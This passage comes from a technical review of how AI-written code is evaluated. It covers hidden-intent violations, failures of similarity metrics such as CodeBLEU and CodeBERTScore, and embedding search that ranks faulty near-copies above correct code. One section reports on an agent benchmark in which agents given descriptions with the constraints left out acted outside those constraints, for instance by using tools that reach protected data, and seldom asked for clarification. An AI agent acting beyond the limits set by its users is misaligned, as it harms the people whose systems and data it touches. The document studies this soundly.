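Richter and Papadakis's figures don't measure how often models misread a request, because they count every task on which all the programs agree and none passes, without checking that the description has several readings. Contest problems are hard, so some of the LiveCodeBench failures are probably wrong algorithms for a problem the model interpreted correctly. That would help explain why making the descriptions less clear had so little effect, although they also point out that the examples in these descriptions make up for some of the missing text. On MBPP+, the rewritten descriptions can cause programs that meet them to be counted as failures. The incomplete version of task 6 only requires a check of whether two numbers differ, but ten programs that do this count as a detrimental collapse.

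The result also depends on the inputs used to compare programs. In their main experiments, Richter and Papadakis took these inputs from the benchmarks' own tests, which ordinary users don't have. When they used 1,000 generated inputs per task instead, the rate of detrimental collapse for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by a factor of up to 1.14 on most of the unclear benchmarks, because the new inputs distinguished fewer wrong programs. But the rate fell by about half on LiveCodeBench.

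### The intent violation rate

In August 2026, Haing and colleagues measured something closer to a user's experience, which is code that passes the visible check and then turns out to break an unstated rule. For each of the 49 tasks in *DevIntent*, they drew five programs and computed

intent violation rate = (programs that pass the stated test but fail a hidden test) / (programs that pass the stated test).

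The overall rate is the average over all tasks on which at least one program passed the stated test.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the stated test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Intent violation rate | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 40.4–68.1% | 50.0–76.5% |
| Tasks counted | 47 | 46 |
| Tasks with a rate of 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Tasks with a rate of 1 | 25 | 27 |

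The confidence intervals overlap too much to say which model did better. On 45 of the 47 tasks, either all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs broke a hidden rule or none did. If each program had broken a hidden rule independently with a probability of 54.5 percent, only about 7 percent of tasks would have had such uniform results. Whether a program met the hidden rules therefore depended almost entirely on the task. It depended much less on the model, since GPT-4.1 always failed on 27 tasks, including all 25 on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 always failed.

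Semantic collapse would produce this pattern, but so could five programs that fail the same hidden test in different ways. The pattern does suggest that sampling the model again would seldom have helped.

The tasks themselves explain much of the pattern. Both models have a rate of 1 on HumanEval/88, where the sorting order depends on whether a sum is odd or even, and on HumanEval/161, where a string without letters must be reversed, because these hidden rules can't be guessed. Other hidden rules contradict the description, so a program that follows the description exactly fails. HumanEval/66 describes a program that sums the character codes in a string, but the hidden test counts only uppercase letters. HumanEval/72 describes one that checks whether the sum of a list is within a limit, but the hidden test also requires the list to read the same in both directions.

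The rate of 0 on HumanEval/25, the prime factors task, is equally uninformative. The usual algorithm produces the hidden order anyway, so the models didn't have to infer that it was required.

A few tasks test something like foresight. HumanEval/12 asks for the longest string in a list, with the hidden rule that an empty list should give `None`. A careful programmer might think of that. Two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's five programs broke the rule, making this one of only two tasks on which its results were mixed. HumanEval/102 asks for the biggest even number in a range. A careful programmer would notice that the range might not contain one, but couldn't know that the requester wanted −1 in that case.

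The intent violation rate therefore measures how often the program a model usually writes for a shortened description breaks the rules that an annotator removed from it. The same model would have a higher rate if the annotator had removed more unusual rules. The results are good evidence that passing one simple test doesn't reliably show that a program meets unstated constraints. They don't show that the models misunderstand intent, or fail on ordinary requests, more than half the time.

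The models may also not have seen the stated test. Haing and colleagues say that the prompt included it, but the template they published contains only the task description. The results for HumanEval/112 fit the template better. Under the description, a program has to check whether a shortened string is a palindrome, but to pass the stated test it must return a pair containing the string and the answer. All ten programs failed, which would be surprising if the models had seen an example of the expected output. If the test was withheld, the experiment shows how models fill gaps from a description alone, and a visible example might have changed some of the results.

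### Newer models working as agents

The most recent evidence concerns agents that use tools to complete whole tasks. In *AM-Bench*, published in October, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses (the programs that supply a model with context and carry out its tool calls). The 48 tasks included setting directory permissions and reporting on access logs. Each task had one full description and six unclear ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Across 20,160 runs, they recorded separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it obeyed the constraints in the full description.

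With full task descriptions, agents finished 77.0 percent of runs and obeyed the constraints in 98.7 percent. When the description left out the goal, they finished only 13.8 percent, so the omission was easy to notice. When it left out the constraints, they finished 77.5 percent but obeyed the constraints in only 4.7 percent. None of those 2,880 runs did both. Agents could have asked for clarification, but in three of the four harnesses they asked in only 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs with unclear descriptions.

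There were no successes across 20 combinations of model and harness, partly because of the design. The environments contain tools that can access protected information or act outside the constraints, and the missing-constraint version of a task removes the instruction not to use them. As in *DevIntent*, the rules are hidden from the model, but here ordinary caution might suggest some of them, such as staying away from stored credentials.

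Repeated runs of the same agent gave different results. Across the six kinds of unclear description, GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36.1 percent of tasks, but in all three attempts on only 12.3 percent. A user who runs an agent several times may therefore get a successful run when a goal or some context is unclear, but no run succeeded when the constraints were missing.

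## Scoring code by its similarity to a reference solution

Comparing a model's programs with one another can't reveal an error that they all share. A reference solution gives researchers something outside the model to compare them with, and an easy way to do this is to measure how similar the text of each program is to the reference. But a program that differs from the reference by one character can do the wrong thing, and a correct program can have very little text in common with it.

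### How the scores work

BLEU, the oldest of the common scores, dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, explain how it carries over to code. It counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that a new program, the candidate, shares with the reference solution. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it. Then

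BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference. If it is shorter, BP = e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the numbers of tokens in the reference and the candidate. Without the penalty, a candidate could score well by being very short.

Ren and colleagues thought that BLEU neglected the grammar and logic of code, so they added three more parts:

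CodeBLEU = α·BLEU + β·BLEU_weight + γ·Match_ast + δ·Match_df.

CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four scores, BLEU, BLEU_weight, Match_ast and Match_df, usually weighted 0.25 each. BLEU_weight compares single tokens and gives keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other tokens. Match_ast is the share of subtrees in the reference's syntax tree that also occur in the candidate's, ignoring the names of variables and functions. Match_df is the equivalent share for data flow, which records which variable each value comes from. In one example, a Java function has four small differences from the reference, including a different number type and a missing bracket. It scores 75.43, 74.91, 61.90 and 66.67 percent on the four parts, which gives a CodeBLEU score of 69.73.

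The data-flow part is meant to catch mistakes such as returning the wrong variable. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function that should compute the mean of an array but returns `x` instead of `y`. Its BLEU score is 95.47 percent and its syntax tree fully matches the reference's, but its data flow differs.

Two unrelated Python programs share many n-grams simply because they are both in Python. *CrystalBLEU* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2022) removes this trivial overlap by computing BLEU without the 500 most frequent n-grams, of up to four tokens each, in a large body of code.

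*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) is meant to compare meanings instead of exact tokens. A neural network trained on code turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding text. The network's input is the task description followed by the program, but the score leaves out the description's vectors. For each token in the candidate, the software finds the most similar token in the reference, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The average of these cosines is the precision P. Matching each reference token to the candidate in the same way gives the recall R. The score combines the two as 2PR / (P + R), or as 10PR / (9P + R) to give recall more weight.

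Zhou and colleagues illustrate CodeBERTScore's advantage with a Java function that returns the position of an item in a list. BLEU and CrystalBLEU both give a higher score to a function that only reports whether the item is in the list than to one that finds its position with a different kind of loop. CodeBERTScore gives the correct function the higher score.

Dong, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *CodeScore*, went further and trained a model to predict test results without running the tests. They generated programs for existing benchmark tasks, ran each on an average of more than 100 tests per task, and recorded

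PassRatio = tests passed / tests run.

Training reduces the squared difference between the model's score and this ratio, and teaches the model to predict whether the program runs at all. CodeScore can take as input the candidate together with the reference solution, the task description or both. Once trained, it scores code without running it, so the score is an estimate based on the code's text.

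### One changed operator

Dristi and Dwyer introduce the problem with a function that checks whether a string is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions:

```python
def is_palindrome(text: str) -> bool:
    for i in range(len(text)):
        if text[i] != text[len(text) - 1 - i]:
            return False
    return True
```

They compare it with two other programs. One changes `!=` to `==`, so it returns `False` as soon as two mirrored characters match. The other is correct but replaces the loop with a single line, `return input_str == input_str[::-1]`, which compares the string with its reverse.

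Dristi and Dwyer measure surface similarity as the average of two scores, one for text and one for syntax trees. The text score depends on how many single-character changes turn one program into the other. The wrong program differs from the reference by one character in about 150, and its surface similarity is 0.99. The correct one-line version scores 0.48. Functional similarity is the share of tested inputs on which two programs give the same output. Dristi and Dwyer report a functional similarity of 0 for the wrong program and 1 for the correct one.

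BLEU can be worked out by hand. The reference has 43 tokens if each name, number, operator and bracket counts as one and line breaks are ignored. With the operator changed, one token, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams no longer match the reference.

| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with `==` | 42/43 | 40/42 | 38/41 | 36/40 | 1 | 0.94 |
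| Correct, in one line | 16/20 | 9/19 | 5/18 | 3/17 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

No cut-off on the similarity score accepts the correct program and rejects the wrong one, because the wrong one scores higher. A cut-off between the two scores accepts only the wrong program.

More elaborate formulas don't help much. By its published definition, CodeBLEU gives the wrong program about 0.98, which is higher than its BLEU score. The keyword part is 0.99. The syntax-tree part is 1 because the operator doesn't affect the tree's shape, and the data-flow part is 1 because it records where values come from but not what the program does with them. CrystalBLEU removes common n-grams, but a single operator must still outweigh everything else the programs share. CodeBERTScore discards punctuation and all symbols except arithmetic operators before comparing tokens. Taken literally, that rule discards both `!=` and `==`,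 so the change can affect the score only through the vectors of neighbouring tokens.

The same calculation can be applied to the two readings of MBPP task 294. Suppose the reference solution returns the largest integer and the candidate returns the largest number of any kind. Both programs use the same function name because the benchmark fixes it. The reference has 22 tokens and the candidate has 26. The four fractions are 22/26, 19/25, 17/24 and 16/23, which give a BLEU score of 0.75.

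For comparison, this program gives the same results as the reference:

```python
def max_integer(values):
    integers = [x for x in values if isinstance(x, int)]
    integers.sort()
    return integers[-1]
```

Its BLEU score is only 0.30, largely because it uses a different variable name and sorts the integers instead of calling `max`. The code for the unintended reading scores higher because it only adds `float` to the same line. On the five lists used earlier to compare the two readings, the higher-scoring candidate agrees with the reference on three and the lower-scoring one on all five.

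If the requester wanted decimals to count, the program with `float` would be right and the reference solution would be wrong, but the scores would be the same. A similarity score measures how close a program is to the reference, so any mistake in the reference carries over to the score.

### Do correct programs look like the reference?

The case for similarity scores depends on two assumptions: correct programs tend to look like the reference solution, and wrong programs tend not to. Both have some basis, since programmers write repetitive code and a program for an entirely different task usually looks different. Ren and colleagues also found that CodeBLEU agreed closely with human judgement. Ten programmers rated the output of several systems from 1 to 5, and on three kinds of task their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with CodeBLEU, compared with 0.92 to 0.97 with BLEU.

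However, those correlations compare the average scores of whole systems, with only three or four systems for each kind of task. A score can rank four systems correctly and still be unreliable for any single program, because errors on individual programs partly cancel out in an average.

The agreement is much weaker for individual programs. Zhou and colleagues compared several scores with test results for programs that OpenAI's Codex wrote for HumanEval tasks in four languages. CodeBLEU's rank correlation with correctness was between 0.20 and 0.33, and CodeBERTScore's was between 0.37 and 0.42. *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures for the same kind of data. The scores therefore give some indication of whether a program is correct, but not enough to decide whether to accept it.

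Part of this modest correlation may come from easy cases, such as code that is unfinished or barely related to the task. Specification mismatch is a harder case because the program is usually a sensible answer to a similar request and is likely to share much of its text with a correct program.

### Pairs chosen to separate looks from behaviour

To test both assumptions, Dristi and Dwyer built LoCaL (short for "Looks Can Lie") in 2025, a benchmark of 3,117 pairs of Python programs. They started with reference solutions for all 164 HumanEval tasks and the 100 longest tasks from each of MBPP, APPS (another programming benchmark), and PIE (a collection of slow programs paired with faster equivalents).

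To get programs that look different from the reference solutions but behave the same, they then asked GPT-4 to make the solutions faster, or used the faster versions already in PIE. To get programs that look similar but behave differently, they used MutPy, a tool that makes small changes to Python code, such as deleting an arithmetic operator or preventing a loop from running.

| Kind of pair | Number | Average surface similarity | Average functional similarity |
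|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and faster version | 465 | 0.644 | 0.985 |
| Reference and mutant | 2,652 | 0.922 | 0.093 |

Dristi and Dwyer measured functional similarity by differential fuzzing, which runs two programs on the same automatically generated inputs and compares their outputs. It doesn't require anyone to supply the right answers, because the reference solution provides them. The steps were:

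1. GPT-4 read the task description and an example input, and proposed rules for valid inputs. The PIE tasks have no descriptions, so it read the reference solution instead.
2. The researchers checked the rules by hand.
3. A program called Atheris generated 2,000 inputs for each pair of functions, or 1,000 for each pair of complete programs, following these rules.
4. Both programs ran on every input, and the software recorded the share of matching outputs.
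5. The researchers repeated the procedure five times, excluded runs that took too long, and averaged the results.

A perfect score would give every pair of equivalent programs the same high value, however different they looked. On 1,000 equivalent pairs from the PIE dataset, all four scores tended to rise with surface similarity, with rank correlations of 0.88 for CodeBERTScore, 0.87 for CodeBLEU, 0.59 for CrystalBLEU and 0.35 for CodeScore. The high correlation is unsurprising for CodeBLEU, which largely measures matching text and syntax, but it is a more serious problem for CodeBERTScore, which was meant to recognise equivalent code that looks different.

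Correct programs therefore score lower for looking unusual. To find out whether wrong programs score lower still, Dristi and Dwyer used distinguishability, a measure from Eghbali and Pradel. It is the average score of equivalent pairs divided by the average score of non-equivalent pairs, so it should be well above 1 for a useful scoring method. They first followed Eghbali and Pradel in making non-equivalent pairs from solutions to different problems. They then replaced these with pairs made of a program and a mutant that never gave the same output as the original in testing. Each set had 100 equivalent and 100 non-equivalent pairs, and they repeated the experiment ten times.

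| Score | Equivalent pairs | Solutions to different problems | Mutants | Distinguishability, different problems | Distinguishability, mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 8.60 | 0.40 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 0.60 |

All four metrics gave the mutants higher scores than the equivalent programs, although every mutant was wrong on every tested input. CrystalBLEU's distinguishability fell by 95.3 percent, from the best of the four to the worst. CrystalBLEU ignores common n-grams, which works well for solutions to different problems because those n-grams are nearly all that such programs share, but a mutant also shares rare n-grams with the program it was made from. CodeBERTScore gives high scores to almost everything, even solutions to different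 problems, which keeps its ratio close to 1, so its 0.90 isn't evidence that it handles mutants better.

These results seem more informative than the prediction errors that Dristi and Dwyer also report. They measured error as the average absolute difference between a pair's score and its functional similarity. The error was higher on LoCaL than on 854 pairs from CodeScore's own test data. It rose from 0.27 to 0.80 for CodeBLEU, from 0.27 to 0.73 for CrystalBLEU, from 0.57 to 0.79 for CodeBERTScore and from 0.08 to 0.75 for CodeScore, an average increase of 0.47.

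About 85 percent of the pairs in LoCaL are mutants, so giving every pair a score of 0 would produce an average error of only about 0.23. Giving every pair a 1 would produce an error of about 0.77, close to those of the four scores. The four scores do badly by this measure, but it is partly unfair to CodeBERTScore, which wasn't designed to equal the share of matching outputs. Zhou and colleagues say that the order in which a score ranks programs matters more than its absolute value. The comparison with mutants avoids this problem because it depends only on which pairs score higher.

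CodeScore learns from examples, so better ones might improve it. Dristi and Dwyer retrained it repeatedly on 2,026 pairs, each time replacing a larger share of its original training data with pairs from LoCaL. They tested it on LoCaL pairs from PIE, which they had left out of training. The average error was 0.46 with no LoCaL pairs in the training data, 0.22 when they made up 10 percent of it, and 0.07 when they made up all of it. On pairs like those in CodeScore's original data, the error rose only from 0.44 to 0.48.

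The improvement is large, but the retrained model may not have learned to score code by what it does. In LoCaL, programs that look almost identical usually behave differently, and those that look less alike usually behave the same. A model could therefore do well by reversing its old scoring pattern and giving near-copies low scores. The held-out pairs have the same pattern, so testing on them can't rule this out. A stronger test would add near-copies that behave identically, such as programs with one renamed variable, and dissimilar programs that behave differently. The small training set also limits the comparison. When retrained without LoCaL data, the model still had an error of 0.44 on the original kind of pair, compared with 0.08 for the published CodeScore.

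### Programs that models actually wrote

LoCaL's wrong programs come from a mutation tool, but language models don't usually fail by flipping one operator in a reference solution. The mutants show how badly a similarity score can go wrong, but not how often it does in practice. Similarity scores might still be useful if most of a model's wrong programs looked unlike the reference.

In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write code for 115 Java tasks that require several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time. They counted a program as correct if it compiled and a model checker found no error within set limits. A model checker is a tool that explores the different orders in which threads can run. They compared the correctness verdicts with scores from CodeBLEU, using only its syntax and data-flow parts, which should be least affected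 by wording.

| Model | Correct on the first attempt | Average CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 0.576 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 0.579 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 0.547 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 37.4% | 0.533 |
| Zephyr 7B | 3.5% | 0.531 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 3.5% | 0.357 |

Zephyr 7B, a small open-weight model, scored almost the same on similarity as DeepSeek-R1 32B, although it wrote less than a tenth as many correct programs. Nearly all of Zephyr's failures were programs that didn't compile. Across all the models, half of the correct programs scored below 0.536, and the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped substantially.

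Average CodeBLEU did track correctness to some extent. Its rank correlation with the share of correct programs is about 0.64 in the published figures for the 23 models, and the same three models come top on both. This fits the pattern in Ren and colleagues' data, where averages are more informative than individual scores.

CONCUR provides limited evidence about specification mismatch because its model checker looks for problems such as threads that block each other forever, not for misread requests. The researchers inspected 115 programs that had passed and confirmed 106 as correct. Most of the other nine departed from the task, for example by passing the wrong values between threads. But the failures in the main comparison are mostly compilation errors and crashes. If CodeBLEU can't reliably separate even these from correct programs, it is unlikely to detect a program that runs without errors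 but implements the wrong reading of the request.

A second set of results comes closer to that case, because its tests check whether a function does what the surrounding code needs. In *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 263 functions from real projects. Given a description and an example of code that calls the function, GPT-5.2-Codex passed the tests on 32.55 percent of first attempts. A model with 0.5 billion parameters that they had trained for this kind of task passed on 22.81 percent, but its CodeBLEU score was slightly higher, at 41.28 out of 100 compared with 41.07. The weaker model had learned from function bodies in public projects, which may have helped its code resemble the references without making it as likely to work.

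### Which inputs count

Functional similarity compares what programs do, so it seems like the obvious replacement, but it also depends on which inputs are run. The palindrome example shows how much the choice of inputs can matter.

The reported functional similarity of 0 can't hold for all strings. Given `"abc"`, the original program returns `False` because the first and last letters differ, and the version with `==` also returns `False` because the middle letter equals itself. This version returns `False` for every string with an odd number of characters, which is the right answer unless the string is a palindrome.

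The functional similarity of this pair therefore depends on the length of the input strings, even though the altered program has the same error in each case. On strings of one or two letters, the programs always disagree, so their similarity is 0. On random strings of nine lower-case letters, they agree more than 99.99 percent of the time, since such a string is almost never a palindrome. On random strings of ten letters, they agree about 18 percent of the time.

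MBPP task 294 has the same problem. The two readings have a functional similarity of 1 if the fuzzer generates no decimals, and 0 if every list has a decimal as its largest number. Choosing between these inputs requires knowing whether decimals can occur, which is unclear from the task description.

Hidden constraints can make the measure too strict or too weak. Dristi and Dwyer give the example of a function that receives a sorted list and its length. If the fuzzer supplied unsorted lists or wrong lengths, two correct programs might give different results, and the measure would be too strict. If the fuzzer never supplied empty lists but users did, the measure would miss a difference that mattered and be too weak. GPT-4 and the researchers who checked its rules could recover a constraint only if it appeared in the description, the example or, for PIE, the reference solution.

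The faster versions in LoCaL agree with their references on 98.5 percent of inputs on average. The disagreements may come from errors in the faster versions or from inputs that the task was never meant to cover, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which.

The share of matching outputs also gives every input equal weight. If a function fails only on an empty list and one of 2,000 inputs is empty, its functional similarity is 0.9995, but the failure matters much more to someone whose program receives an empty list every morning. For deciding whether to accept a program, the inputs on which its output differs from the reference's are more useful than the percentage, because a person can check which output is right in each case.

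### Why the scores are still in use

Despite these weaknesses, Dristi and Dwyer found 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU in their evaluations, largely because it is more convenient than running the code. Running unfamiliar code requires a secure environment and the right libraries, and somebody has to write the tests. Ghoummaid and colleagues at the engineering company Bosch point out that tests are especially hard to get for specialised languages such as Verilog and COBOL, and for private code whose documentation stays inside a company. They also argue that a program with a small syntax error can still be valuable to an engineer who can fix it, even though it would fail every test.

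Habit also affects how researchers use similarity scores. Liu and colleagues used CodeBLEU's default weights so that readers could compare their results with earlier ones. However, they treat tests as the main measure of correctness and, reasonably, report similarity only as additional information about how closely the code resembles the original. Researchers can also use a similarity score to track whether a model's output is moving towards a project's usual style, or to compare systems roughly when nobody can run the code.

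Similarity scores are more trustworthy when a task has essentially one acceptable answer. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on repairing small bugs, the share of outputs identical to the reference correlated with human ratings at 0.999, higher than BLEU or CodeBLEU. They attribute this to such repairs usually having only one correct form, though the correlation is based on only three systems. Most requests for new code can be met in many ways. In *CODE-DITING*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue for using reviewing models, which can judge a program without a reference solution, partly because similarity scores penalize correct code that differs from the reference.

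In everyday programming, there is usually no reference solution, and tools instead use similarity to search for existing code that resembles a request.

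## Retrieving code by similarity

A coding assistant finds existing code by comparing it with the request, then shows the best matches to the user or adds them to the model's prompt for generating new code. Similarity search is good at finding code on the right topic, but much worse at telling a correct program from a slightly altered copy that does the wrong thing.

### How assistants search

The simplest tool is grep, which finds exact strings such as a function name. Most commercial coding agents start with keyword searches and let the language model discard irrelevant matches, according to *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026). Semantic search can find code without knowing the exact words. Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search* describes how it works in the Cursor coding tool:

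1. The software splits a project into chunks, such as functions and classes.
2. An embedding model, a neural network that represents text as a vector, converts each chunk, and a database stores the vectors.
3. The same model converts the user's request into a vector.
4. The software matches this vector against the stored ones and returns the closest chunks.

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

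cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (‖q‖ ‖s‖),

where q represents the request and s the snippet. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A question about authentication can therefore find a file called `middleware/session.ts`, even if the word "authentication" never appears in it.

Semantic search isn't always better than keyword search with tools like grep. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, found that agents answered 65.2 percent of questions about a project correctly with semantic search, but 46.2 percent when they delegated keyword searches to a second agent. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports a much smaller gain, with 2 percent less time per task and no change in quality. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs.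 Grep*, found that keyword search matched an embedding model on Python projects once a language model had added likely function and variable names to the query. All three comparisons are mainly about finding the right part of a project, and they don't show whether a search can distinguish correct code from a faulty version of it.

### ExecRetrieval

*EXECRETRIEVAL* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026), published in September, tests this directly. Its benchmark has 939 Python tasks from ten areas, including geometry and dates. Each task has a description, one correct program, a set of tests, and four wrong variants of the program (one task has three). GPT-5.4 wrote nearly all the programs and tests, and made each variant by a single targeted edit, such as changing a comparison. Kapoor and Khan ran all the programs to confirm that the correct ones pass all their tests and that each variant fails at least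 one.

All 4,694 programs go into one collection, and each description serves as a query. The main score is

exec@k = the share of queries for which at least one of the top k results passes the query's tests.

The retrieval metric resembles pass@k, except that k counts search results instead of generated programs. Kapoor and Khan tested 23 configurations of embedding models and BM25, a standard keyword score that gives more weight to rare words.

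| System | exec@1 | exec@3 | exec@5 | exec@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 33.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 32.9% | 88.9% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Mistral Embed | 22.4% | 79.5% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 21.4% | 78.4% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| OpenAI 3-large | 11.3% | 70.1% | 93.9% | 98.5% |
| BM25 | 5.8% | 23.4% | 32.8% | 42.2% |

Gemini Embedding 2 ranked a passing program in the top ten for every query but first for only a third. When its first result was wrong, that result was a variant of the correct program in 624 of 628 cases (99.4 percent). For the next three systems, the share was between 91.5 and 98.1 percent.

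Choosing at random among the five near-copies would put the correct program first 20 percent of the time. The best system does better, but 18 of the 23 embedding configurations do worse, even though a variant scored at least as high as the correct program in only 44.3 percent of comparisons across all of them. This is possible because the correct program has to beat all four variants to come first. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the others, the correct program would come first in (1/2)⁴ = 6.25 percent of queries and be in the top three in (1 + 4 + 6)/16, or about 69 percent. OpenAI's model, at 11.3 and 70.1 percent, is fairly close to this pattern, so its low first-place rate could simply mean that small edits move the vector in arbitrary directions.

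One task, `lowest_set_bit`, concerns the last 1 in a number's binary form. The number 12 is 1100 in binary, so its lowest set bit has the value 4. A common Python expression for this value is `n & -n`, and changing `&` to `|` gives −4 for 12 instead. Gemini Embedding 2's top five results were the five versions of the benchmark's function, but it ranked three wrong versions above the correct one.

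The type of edit made little difference. Variants with a wrong comparison scored at least as high as the correct program in 48.0 percent of cases, the highest rate of any type, and those without a check for special cases had the lowest rate, 39.3 percent. The size of the edit didn't matter much either. The rate was 43.4 percent for changes of a single character and 39.5 percent for changes of more than 20. Kapoor and Khan also combined up to four errors in the same function and tested four of the embedding models on 371 tasks. The rate was 49.0 percent with one error and 47.6 percent with four.

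One possible reason is that the names in the code stay the same. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed variables and functions without changing what the programs did, and models generally did worse at tasks including code search when the names were uninformative or misleading. If an embedding depends heavily on names, a changed operator will have little effect on it.

Some of the variants labeled wrong are less wrong than the label suggests. One description asks for the smallest power of two that is at least as large as "a given positive integer n". A variant deletes the check `if n < 2` but still gives the right answer for every positive integer. It fails only because a test uses 0, which the description excludes. Kapoor and Khan acknowledge that tests may go beyond the description. The problem is unlikely to explain the overall result, since variants with a deleted check make up only 8.8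 percent of the total.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Kapoor and Khan added the near-copies deliberately, so the 33.1 percent isn't an estimate of how often search fails in practice. To see how much the result depends on the number of near-copies, they removed some of them for each query and averaged over every possible selection. The table gives the share of queries with a correct first result.

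| System | No near-copies | One | Two | Three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 99.3% | 67.8% | 50.7% | 40.2% | 33.1% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 98.4% | 71.8% | 54.1% | 41.8% | 32.9% |
| Mistral Embed | 92.8% | 61.5% | 42.5% | 30.4% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.6% | 61.3% | 40.9% | 29.0% | 21.4% |
| Random choice among the versions | 100% | 50% | 33.3% | 25% | 20% |

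The leading systems almost always rank the correct program first when there are no near-copies. A single near-copy makes the first result unreliable, although these systems still do better than a coin toss.

Nobody has measured how often real searches return such near-copies. Kapoor and Khan give reasons to expect them. Earlier studies found that 70 percent of code on GitHub is copies of earlier files, and that about half of the groups of copied code contain inconsistent changes. An index of a project's history also includes versions from before bugs were fixed, and an agent may store its own failed attempts.

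Search systems are also poor at recognising wrong code written by people. *CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 systems on submissions to 348 programming-contest problems and on 467 real Java bugs paired with their fixes. It measured how often a system scored a correct program higher than a wrong one for the same query, where chance would give 50 percent. The best system, Voyage-code-3, reached 59.6 percent on the contest submissions and 68.2 percent on the Java bugs. On the contest submissions, 19 of the 23 systems scored below 50 percent.

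The Java result may be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the queries as summaries of the fixed code and their wording could favour that version. BM25, which only matches words, reached 64.9 percent on the same pairs. Even so, the best results on natural errors are close to those on ExecRetrieval with one near-copy, which suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to planted edits.

Failed programs written by language models cause similar trouble. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, built a collection of 3,414 contest solutions by Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, of which 1,065 passed every test. When the top ten results for a text query included both correct and failed solutions to the problem, every embedding model they tested ranked a failed solution above all the correct ones more than 55 percent of the time. But more than two thirds of the solutions in the collection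 had failed, so a random order would also often put a failed one first.

*xCodeEval* (Khan, Bari and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark, also has search tasks in which only programs that pass their tests count as relevant. Its wrong programs are ordinary contest submissions, which can differ from correct ones in many ways, so its scores can't isolate the effect of one small error.

### Repairing the ranking

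Running tests on the retrieved programs is the most direct fix. The correct program is in Gemini Embedding 2's top five for 99.7 percent of ExecRetrieval queries, so anyone with the benchmark's tests could run five programs and almost always find it. Most users don't have such tests, and weak tests can miss the error. In the power-of-two task, for example, changing `n < 2` to `n <= 2` makes the function wrong only when `n` is 2.

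Another option is a reranker, a second model that reads the request together with each candidate and reorders the results. Kapoor and Khan haven't tested any on their near-copies. Xue and colleagues tested four publicly available rerankers on text-to-code searches of the contest solutions, and all four lowered ranking quality, by 0.1 to 8.3 percent. A reranker they trained themselves, partly on failed solutions to other problems, improved these searches. Rerankers may therefore need training on plausible wrong code before they can help.

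Developers can train embedding models to tell similar pieces of code apart. In contrastive training, the model learns to place a query's vector close to a relevant snippet and far from irrelevant ones, called negatives. Hard negatives, which closely resemble the right answer, teach it finer distinctions. GitHub credited them with the largest quality gains in a Copilot embedding model it announced in 2025. Its average score on several search benchmarks was 0.498, up from 0.362 for the previous model. For a question about finding one namespace by name, the new model returned the function `findOne`, while the old one had returned `find`, which fetches several.

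However, `find` is a working function with a different purpose from `findOne`, not a faulty copy of it. *SweRank* (2025) likewise takes its hard negatives from other functions in the same project. Training on these should help a model choose the right function, but not necessarily the correct version of it.

Geng and colleagues trained two models on pairs of good and bad code, including correct and wrong contest submissions. This training improved the models' preference for the better version by up to 20 to 30 percent, with little loss in their ability to find relevant code. The training and test problems were different but came from the same collection, so the gain might be smaller on other kinds of error.

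*Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write variants that look like the original program but behave differently, and checked them with tests. Before training on such examples, an embedding model almost never recognised that a variant behaved differently from the original. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.03, and training raised it to 0.56. The score for pairs that look alike and behave the same stayed at 1, so the model hadn't simply learned to reject near-copies, as the retrained CodeScore may have done.

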